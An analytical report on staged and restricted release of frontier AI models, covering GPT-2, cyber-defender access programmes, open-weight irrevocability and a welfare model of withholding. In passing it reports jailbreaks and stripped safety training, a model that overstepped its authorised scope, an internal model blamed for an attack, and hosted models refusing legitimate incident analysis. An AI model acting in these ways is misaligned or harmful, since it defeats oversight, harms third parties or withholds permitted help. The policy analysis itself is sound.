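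These are examples, so a signatory can choose other safeguards. But the code also calls for quick evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, which can be defined by user access, among other things. A developer could use this rule to create real stages by repeating its tests each time the number of users grows tenfold and holding the number steady until it has the results.

### GPT-2 in 2019

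OpenAI released GPT-2 over nine months, starting with the smallest version. The sizes below are numbers of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

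OpenAI's main concern was that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk. Between releases, the company looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text. The samples published in May were meant to help people and software learn to recognise such text, and researchers assess the model's biases. They included outputs from the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version, so researchers could begin building detectors for it six months before its public release.

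In November, OpenAI concluded that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that people found the model's text convincing and that detecting it remained difficult. The lack of strong evidence of misuse was some reassurance about the largest version, which had only about twice as many parameters as the August version. It would have been much less reassuring if OpenAI had gone straight from the smallest version to one twelve times its size.

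GPT-2 was a staged release in the strict sense, because OpenAI could have stopped after any version. The stages limited how much new capability OpenAI released at once, but OpenAI couldn't take back a version it had already published.

### Structured access and the gradient of release

Later developers mostly kept the parameters private and let people use their models through an API. Toby Shevlane calls this "structured access". As Toh and Jain summarise it, the developer provides a capability through a controlled interface, which lets it enforce rules on use, monitor users and end their access. A company that hosts a model can therefore offer the full version to a small group, whereas OpenAI could limit the published GPT-2 only by releasing a weaker version.

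Irene Solaiman describes release as a gradient rather than a choice between open and closed. It runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and APIs to downloadable weights and full openness, and the developer has less control at each step. Treating staged release as one position on the gradient can be misleading, because a staged release moves along it over time. For example, a company might begin with ten partners, then open an API to the public, and publish the weights a year later.

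### Revocability and open weights

A release is revocable if the developer can end it. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can close one account, withdraw one function or switch the model off. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 and bring it back 19 days later.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working.

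*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same asymmetry: a company can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall them after release. Some of its contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the framework is hard to dismiss as an attack by a competitor with closed models. It recommends that open-weight developers set the capability levels that trigger action more conservatively, since they will have fewer ways to respond after release.

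Hosting a model for a time before publishing its weights can reduce the risk, but the risk that remains becomes permanent at publication. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden problem, and three months of hosted use would reveal such a problem 70% of the time. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to about 7%. If the problem then appears in the fourth month, a company still hosting the model can act on it, while one that has published the weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

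The evidence from hosted use is also incomplete, because people who download a model can change it. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Three months without incident on a hosted model with filters therefore don't show what would happen without the filters. Casper and colleagues recommend testing models after deliberate tampering. A developer could require a good result on such a test before publishing the weights.

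Revoking access to a hosted model doesn't undo everything either. An exploit a user has already obtained works until someone fixes the flaw. Competitors may also have distilled the model by training their own on its answers. OpenAI sees groups attempting this, according to The Indian Express. A successful copy would stay in use after OpenAI closed the accounts used to make it.

### Restricted release to defenders

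Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. TensorFeed, an anonymous website, describes about 12 vetted partners in a $100 million programme with a single level of access. These figures are only a rough guide, since the site gives no source for them.

OpenAI began Daybreak, its programme for defenders, in June 2026 and divided it into two tiers in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red provides models trained specifically for security research, including finding unknown flaws and proving that an attacker could exploit them.

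OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* allows customers to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. A model usually can't check who owns a server, so much of the protection has to come from choosing customers carefully and being able to identify anyone who breaks the rule.

The Daybreak Red tier complies with far more security requests than the Daybreak Blue tier. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of security requests, and with 2% when used through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model in Daybreak Red, complied with 95%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI reported these figures, and TechRadar could not verify them.

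TechRadar describes the requests as typical work for defenders, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes them as advanced tasks, such as combining several exploits into one attack. Axios' description is more plausible, because OpenAI would probably not recommend Blue to most defenders if it refused 98% of their ordinary work.

Axios also reports that Blue removes the system-level cyber guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol. If that raises compliance by only half a percentage point, nearly all the refusals of advanced requests must come from the model's own training. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is not clearly more skilled. On a difficult test of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, OpenAI found that Sol in the Blue tier did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when each could take 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600. Red customers seem to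 gain as much from fewer refusals as from greater capability. An attacker who found a reliable way past Sol's refusals might therefore get much of the same help without joining Daybreak.

OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red on 5 November. The company rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, compared with "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that access was limited because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyber attacks in the wrong hands. Select Red customers got it first, and OpenAI said all approved Red customers would get it over the coming weeks.

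This is a restricted release with a gradual start. OpenAI has promised access to more members of an approved group, but not to anyone outside it. The Indian Express reports that the expansion will happen in the "coming weeks" and mentions no result that would stop it, so the expansion does not count as a stage.

GPT-5.6-Cyber followed a similar course. Trusted partners had early access, some Daybreak members got the model in August, and OpenAI opened it to all Red customers on the day it introduced GPT-6 Cyber. The timing suggests that the newer model may have prompted the expansion, although OpenAI could also have been satisfied with what it saw over those three months.

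A restricted model benefits more people than its approved customers. Axios reports that companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike can build OpenAI's Daybreak models into security products and use them in work for clients. If 20 companies each did this for 500 clients, 10,000 organisations would have some indirect access to the model's abilities. This spreads the defensive benefit widely, but OpenAI then depends on these companies to notice clients who misuse the products.

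### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released one model under two names in June 2026. The public version, Fable 5, has safeguards meant to block dangerous cyber work, while approved users got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. This arrangement combines a general release of most functions with a restricted release of the most dangerous ones.

People can use Fable, the public version, for ordinary work without waiting for Anthropic to decide who may use the model for hacking. But this works only as long as Fable's safeguards keep its users from reaching functions reserved for Mythos, the restricted version. The jailbreak reported before Fable 5's suspension let users reach one of those functions, and limiting the number of people who use Mythos doesn't prevent that.

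The same approach would fail with open weights, because users could remove Fable's safeguards from their own copies. Under the EU code, a developer's report to regulators must describe each version on the market and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks.

OpenAI divides access in a similar way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber both have a "Critical" rating, but the public can use Astra and only approved security customers can use GPT-6 Cyber. The kind of release therefore depends on the developer's safeguards and its choice of users as well as on the capability threshold.

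### Astra and Argon

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "over the coming days". By 10 September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) had described it as OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model. According to the article, Astra's cyber capability is the reason for its tighter restrictions, which include stricter isolation and monitoring of how it uses tools.

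OpenAI released Astra to successively larger groups, but the first stage lasted only a few days. A stage that short might reveal overloaded servers or a filter that blocks too much, but it is unlikely to expose a careful criminal. OpenAI had done most of its safety checks before 3 September, so the important decision was whether to launch at all.

The release of Astra's cyber functions looks more like a real attempt to separate users by risk. Mathrubhumi, citing a security company, reports that vetted defenders can use a less restricted version through Daybreak. OpenAI has said it plans to expand that access and relax some cyber safeguards. If it says beforehand what evidence would justify relaxing them, this part of the release will be properly staged.

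Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it said it would withhold the model from the public for now and give it only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). By 12 October, UK AISI, a government institute, was also testing Argon. This testing helps Google decide about a wider release, but isn't itself a wider release. Argon counts as a restricted release until Google commits to opening it further, even if Google privately regards this as a first stage.

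### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of vetting

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company withholding a model because of its behaviour.

The reason for restricting a model affects which kind of release is suitable. Vetting users reduces misuse by keeping the model away from people with bad intentions. It does much less against a model that oversteps its instructions, since such a model could attack somebody else's server while doing a legitimate task for an honest security company. The developer can instead limit the model's functions, for example by cutting off its internet access, or withhold the model until its behaviour improves. OpenAI appears to recognise this, since its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's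 newer restricted model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set.

A company can withhold one version and keep developing the product. UK AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The withheld version can still cause harm if someone steals it or the company uses it internally. The EU code generally requires signatories to protect a model's parameters until they publish or securely delete them, so that duty continues after a cancelled launch.

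### Safety stage or product schedule?

Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, offered Mistral Large 4 through an API before the planned publication of its weights. From outside, this looks like the code's example of keeping parameters private at first, but the reason could equally be commercial, since it is easier to charge for a model that nobody can yet run for free.

To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to know whether anything seen during the API period could have led Mistral to keep the weights private. Whether Mistral met its planned publication date wouldn't settle this, since a model can pass a genuine safety test on time and products are often late. A condition for release that Mistral announced in advance would be better evidence, as would tests of what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards. Without either, the API period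 is best classed as a product schedule. It could still have improved safety if Mistral happened to notice a problem and fix it before publishing the weights.

The table gives the terms of each release. "None known" marks a release with no known public condition for moving to the next stage.

| Model | Who | Which functions | When | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Anyone | Four versions, from smallest to largest | February to November 2019 | Review of misuse and detection, with no fixed pass mark |
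| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Full model, for defensive work | From April 2026 | None known |
| Fable 5 | The public | Most functions, with cyber safeguards | From 9 June 2026, with a 19-day suspension | Already public |
| Mythos 5 | Approved users | Same model with fewer restrictions | From June 2026 | None known |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Some Daybreak members, then all Red customers | Advanced security work | August, then 5 November 2026 | None known |
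| GPT-6 Astra | Limited organisations, then paying users and developers | General use, with fewer cyber restrictions for vetted defenders | From 3 September 2026 | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Limited group | Not specified | From 30 September 2026 | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI | None | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | None known |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Select Daybreak Red customers, then all approved ones | Advanced security work | From 5 November 2026, expanding over "the coming weeks" | None known |
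| Mistral Large 4 | API customers, then anyone | Hosted model, then downloadable weights | API first, weights planned for later | None known |

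## Does staged release reduce harm? The argument and its objections

Supporters of staged release argue that a dangerous capability does less damage if careful people get it first. They can find the model's faults and repair the weaknesses it could exploit, which leaves less to attack when everyone else gets access. The argument has six premises:

1. Vetting keeps the model away from the people most likely to abuse it.
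2. Early stages reveal faults that testing missed.
3. Defenders use the interval to protect themselves and others.
4. Nobody else offers the same capability in the meantime.
5. The harm would come from release, not from the developer's own use of the model.
6. The costs of restricting access are smaller than the harm it averts.

If rivals match a restricted model within months, any lasting benefit from the restriction has to come mainly from what defenders do in those months. If no rival ever caught up, the restriction would prevent misuse for as long as it lasted, even if defenders did nothing.

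### Whether vetting keeps abusers out

Violent groups use public AI products. According to University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times (2026), Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes including designing explosive devices. AI developers' policies forbid this. Such a group would probably fail a check on its identity and purpose, so vetting could prevent it from using a stronger model until somebody published an equivalent.

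*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists other options for attackers with more resources: stealing the model's parameters, distilling it, buying access through an intermediary and using a comparable foreign model. The state-sponsored group that got Claude's help by claiming the work was defensive might also have gained access by making the same claim in an application.

Each approved customer gives attackers another possible way to reach the model. Suppose each customer has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per month of having its login stolen. Over six months, the chance of at least one theft is 3% with 50 customers, 26% with 500 and 95% with 5,000. A stolen login is less serious than stolen parameters, because the developer can close the account once it notices the theft. Still, a programme that admits enough defenders to matter is harder to keep secure.

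Vetting matters less when the public can use the same model behind filters. Transformer reports that by December 2025 UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in every system it tested. Vetting therefore probably reduces the number of abusers more than it stops the most skilled ones.

### Faults that appear only in use

In some well-documented cases, use has revealed problems that tests had missed. Outsiders noticed that GPT-4o had begun to encourage self-harm, and the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension became known only after its launch. These cases are good evidence for keeping a model revocable, but both models were already public, so the cases don't show that a small first stage would have caught the problems.

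A small stage can catch a moderately rare fault if it lasts long enough. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, and 1,000 early users each have 20 conversations a day. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them encounters it within a week. With ten million users at the same rate of use, it would appear about 2,000 times a day. The early stage would therefore prevent much harm if someone recognised the one or two cases that occurred.

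The forum post *Staged release* argues that staging seems unnecessary if a developer already tests well, leaves a safety margin, makes its models resistant to jailbreaks and monitors their use. It adds that most new models advance too little to need a gradual introduction. But it also expresses doubt that any developer does all of this very well, and predicts that staging will become more important once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

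Both of those qualifications now matter more. UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In April 2026, the institute recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. OpenAI has since rated a model "Critical" in cyber security.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

To judge whether a programme such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing works, an outsider needs to know how many flaws users have fixed, because finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone.

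OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber, reported by The Indian Express, show how different the two counts can be. The company's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI has sent the kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches.

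These results are impressive evidence of discovery, but they don't include a count of completed repairs. A proposed patch still needs a maintainer to check it, a distributor to ship it and an administrator to install it. The other 360 exploited flaws were already known. Until users install the fixes, attackers would also have reason to steal a collection of working exploits.

OpenAI's own researchers found the Firefox flaws, which supports delaying a release while the developer looks for flaws and reports them. That work didn't depend on giving outside defenders early access. Early access helps more when the vulnerable system is private, such as a bank's internal software, or when only the system's owner has the knowledge needed to repair it.

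Commey describes one attempt to speed up the later steps. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects vulnerability findings made with AI, checks them and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. According to the announcement, intake had begun, but it included no figures for repair times.

### One lead time, fast and slow patching

A fixed head start is worth much more to an organisation that patches quickly. Suppose that a developer gives defenders six months before opening a model to everyone, and that attackers would take a year on average to get an equivalent elsewhere. Commey's formula for the chance that a defender is protected before either event is

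P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is 1 divided by the defender's average time to put protection in place, and λ is 1 divided by the attackers' average time to find a substitute. The table applies the formula to three invented organisations.

| Average time to patch | Protected in time with a 6-month lead | With a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
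| 1 month | 92% | 92% |
| 6 months | 52% | 63% |
| 12 months | 32% | 43% |

The fastest organisation gains almost nothing from a longer lead, because its remaining risk is that attackers get a substitute in the first few weeks. For the slowest organisation, doubling the lead adds 11 percentage points, while halving its patching time adds 20. A developer that wants to protect hospitals might therefore do more good by paying engineers to install fixes than by extending the restriction.

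If attackers need three months on average and a defender needs two years, a one-year lead succeeds about 11% of the time. An unlimited lead would do no better, because attackers nearly always get a substitute first. Commey recommends ending the defenders' window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems. Most of 2026's restricted releases lack a condition of this kind.

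The formula assumes that patching is equally likely to finish in any month. It gives no value to a late patch, although a late patch still prevents some attacks. A published patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, which makes slow installation more dangerous than the table suggests.

### How soon others catch up

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. It matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on cyber ranges. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months when it tested models from the first nine months of 2025.

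The institute describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. The estimate of the gap rests on few models, and the result for ranges is weaker because there are fewer of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released. The testers also did little to bring out the open models' full ability, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

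Attackers may prefer an open model even when it is weaker, because it is cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, the cyber range run that cost about $85 with Opus cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help a great deal if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

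The estimate predates any open model that might match April's big advances, and UK AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether open models would repeat them. The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

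Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps when it came out five months earlier, so Kimi K3's result on this range fits the estimated lag. Kimi K3 was further behind in writing exploits. On 41 recent flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program. The strongest models achieved it 20 times on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in these tests.

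Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, according to Commey, so a criminal would need to rent expensive hardware or pay a hosting company. An attacker may therefore be unable to use a model as soon as its weights are published, and the same applies to a small hospital trying to defend itself.

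Competing closed models can shorten a head start much more. Digital Watch reports UK AISI's view that recent gains in cyber capability were not limited to one model family. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public the same month Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so attackers didn't necessarily get equal help from it. But once it was public, much of the value of restricting Mythos Preview depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

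Özcan and colleagues made the general point in 2025 that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. A supporter of staging can reply that restrictions may also slow rivals down. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness in cyber tasks. If rivals learn partly from a leading model's answers, withholding its most dangerous functions from the public gives them less to copy. Their lag would then be partly a result of the restrictions, and a poor guide to how long they would stay behind without them.

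### Rebuilding and filtering biological tools

A developer may try to withhold a specialised biological design tool while publishing a paper about it. In October 2026, UK AISI investigated whether coding agents could get around this by building the tool from its published description. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a paper from the same month on the same question, gave agents training resources and a fixed budget of time and computing power, then measured how well the tools they built worked.

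The results varied by tool. For PMPNN, which designs protein sequences, the agents came close to the released model's accuracy. For CMD, they matched or exceeded the published score for producing valid molecules. No attempt at RFD3 clearly succeeded, even though the researchers had narrowed the task. Giving agents the full paper instead of only its abstract helped modestly with PMPNN and didn't consistently help with the others. Leaving details out of a publication may therefore offer little protection.

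The agents may have remembered some of these tools from their training data, and *ReproBAIT* found partial evidence of this, so a tool that wasn't in that data might be harder to rebuild. The researchers also supplied the training resources, which an outsider might not have. They conclude that withholding code doesn't guarantee control and that restricting access to data deserves more study.

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. If this worked permanently, the developer could publish the weights without a long period of restricted access. The UK AI Security Institute tested the method on open-weight protein models and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that further training could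 quickly restore the removed knowledge in some cases. A filtered model may also retain some dangerous information in what it learned from harmless data.

Results for language models are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on filtered text, and the models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous material. But Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A filtered model could also answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

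The two kinds of model may differ because a protein model can infer a missing sequence from related ones, whereas a language model can't easily infer a laboratory method it has never read. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that developers of powerful biological models need vetted access as well as filtering, because coding agents can do the retraining. The filtering results therefore support combining safeguards more than they support skipping restricted release.

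### Harm before release

OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause of the attack on Hugging Face, so no limit on customers would have prevented it. Business Today, citing Axios, describes unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

These facts show that a model can cause harm without being released. The argument for staged release requires only that release adds to the harm from internal use, which is plausible for misuse because outsiders include criminals. But a company that treats restriction as its main safeguard may neglect the risks of its own internal use. It may also keep using a withheld model to build the next one, so capability keeps advancing while outsiders cannot examine the withheld model.

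### Who bears the costs

Hugging Face's response to the attack also shows how restrictions can hurt defenders. Commey recounts that the company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence from leaving the company.

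The incident doesn't establish how often hosted models obstruct legitimate work, because Hugging Face didn't name the models and nobody ran a matched comparison. Supporters of restriction can answer that vetted responders could keep a self-hosted model ready, or use an emergency mode in which the provider authorises one investigation and keeps a record of it. Both would preserve most of the restriction, but an organisation has to arrange them before an attack.

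Outside researchers lose access too. Some research requires a model's parameters, including some of UK AISI's own, according to the institute. A restricted programme for security companies doesn't help an academic studying why models misbehave. Access can also depend on nationality, as when the US government barred non-citizens from Fable 5 and UK AISI temporarily lost access to new models. A hospital in Nairobi runs much of the same software as one in Boston, so protecting only one country's organisations leaves similar targets exposed elsewhere.

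Commercial interests make a developer's judgement of these drawbacks less reliable. Controlled access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent whether or not it improves security. Commey points out that commercial interests can also favour open release, because a company may publish weights to undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. A developer that restricts access could make its motives easier to judge by publishing how many fixes its approved users have completed, how many applicants it has rejected and what would end the restriction.

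### A welfare model of withholding

Commey's paper combines several of these premises in a mathematical model. A social planner chooses among four policies: controlled access, a defenders' window followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Three groups respond to the chosen policy: sophisticated attackers, who can find substitutes and remove safeguards; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, who are spread across many organisations.

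The model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, each with a constant chance per unit of time. It also assumes that access is all or nothing and that the developer keeps to its announced policy. Each policy produces a continuing flow of benefits and harms, discounted over time, and may carry a one-time loss. For open weights, this loss arises because they can't be recalled. The formula for the defenders' window leaves out leaks by approved users and fixes that don't work.

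Sophisticated attackers find substitutes at rate λₛ, and defenders find them at rate λ_d. Restriction gives the attackers more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λₛ is greater than λ_d. The paper's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

A second result concerns who gains from immediate release. By a given time t, release adds

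q × e^(−λt)

to a group's expected capability, where q is how useful the model is to that group and λ is its rate of finding substitutes. With the baseline rates and equal usefulness, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year anyway. Release raises both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. An opportunist with no other source gains the full 100.

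Release can easily help attackers more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at a rate of 0.2, release helps attackers about 3.7 times as much. Even attackers who find substitutes quickly can gain more than defenders if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey then proves that, in a simplified version, faster substitution by attackers always strengthens the case for broad release over controlled access. The two policies are equally good at no more than one speed of substitution, and possibly at none, because severe opportunistic misuse or a large irreversible loss can make controlled access better at every speed. When release brings in many more effective defenders, making each of them more productive lowers the speed at which the policies are equally good.

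With the paper's baseline numbers, a defenders' window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067 in the model's units. Open weights with safeguards are nearly tied with it at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted weights at −1.955. The window is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so he warns against treating its length as a recommendation.

He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

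| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders' window, then release | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrowing the assumed ranges cut controlled access's share to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%. The share was 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Commey chose the inputs for illustration and lists six that still need measuring, including how long attackers would take to get a substitute and the time from access to installed protection.

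The model is therefore a poor basis for judging whether Anthropic should have restricted Mythos Preview, but it is more useful for checking arguments for restriction. A company that claims restricting release gives defenders more time should be able to say which attackers it is delaying, by how long, and what defenders will finish before the delay ends.

### Which harms staging suits

Restricting a model can reduce harm by postponing misuse and by giving people time to make later misuse less damaging. The second benefit can outlast the restriction, but its potential size varies greatly between harms.

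| Named harm | What people can do during the interval | What remains when access widens |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Find flaws and install fixes | Unpatched systems and flaws in new code |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Screen orders, improve detection, develop treatments | Dangerous knowledge and most human vulnerability |
| Loss of control | Improve monitoring and limit agents' permissions | Tendencies that early use didn't reveal |
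| Automated AI research | Prepare outside oversight | A lead the developer has gained by using the model itself |
| Manipulation | Build detectors and warn the public | People about as persuadable as before |
| Fraud | Strengthen banks' checks | Victims whom those checks don't protect |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Improve filters and reporting | Image generators that people have already modified |

The argument for staged release is strongest for cyber attacks. Once a hospital fixes a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw against it, even if they all have the model. Critics can object that programmers keep writing new flaws and that next year's model will find old ones that this year's missed. Defenders can reduce the number of new flaws by running the model on code before shipping it, but they can't avoid the problem of better models finding old ones, so each large advance may need its own period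 of limited release.

Human biology can't be patched overnight like software. A vaccine usually protects against one agent or a few related ones, so an attacker with general knowledge can choose another. Recipes for biological agents are already widely available, as Hindustan Times notes, so an attacker would mainly want a model's help making them work. That help would be just as useful after a six-month restriction as before it.

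Delaying access has value even if nobody uses the time to prepare. In the influenza scenario from the forecasting survey, AI added 950 expected deaths a year, so a restriction that fully blocked AI assistance for six months would avert about 475 expected deaths. That benefit ends when access widens, which supports restricting the most dangerous biological functions indefinitely for everyone except vetted scientists.

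Some preparation in biology does last. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping to build weapons. RAND researchers cited in the article recommend several layers of protection, including screening of the materials an attacker would need. A developer could wait for such screening before widening access, but DNA suppliers in many countries would have to adopt it first, which could take years.

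Staged release is poorly suited to limiting manipulation because vetting is meant to screen out users who might cause harm, and when a chatbot manipulates the person talking to it, the user is the victim. Restricting access still reduces the number of people exposed, and it can temporarily keep a persuasive model from a political campaign. But a campaign could train its own from a small open-weight model. An early release to a small group is also unlikely to reveal slight changes of opinion that matter only across millions of people.

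The main difficulty with using staged release against fraud and abuse imagery is that substitutes already exist. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators are the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Withholding a new generator does little to limit the use of existing ones, but a developer still has reason not to release one that makes the material easier to produce or more realistic.

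Gradual access can help limit loss of control because each new group of users gives an agent unfamiliar tasks, and the developer can withdraw a hosted model if it starts to exceed its instructions. The risk then depends on how many actions the agent can take and how closely people watch them, so a developer should expand the agent's permissions in stages, as well as the number of customers. These stages have to start inside the company, before any customer has access.
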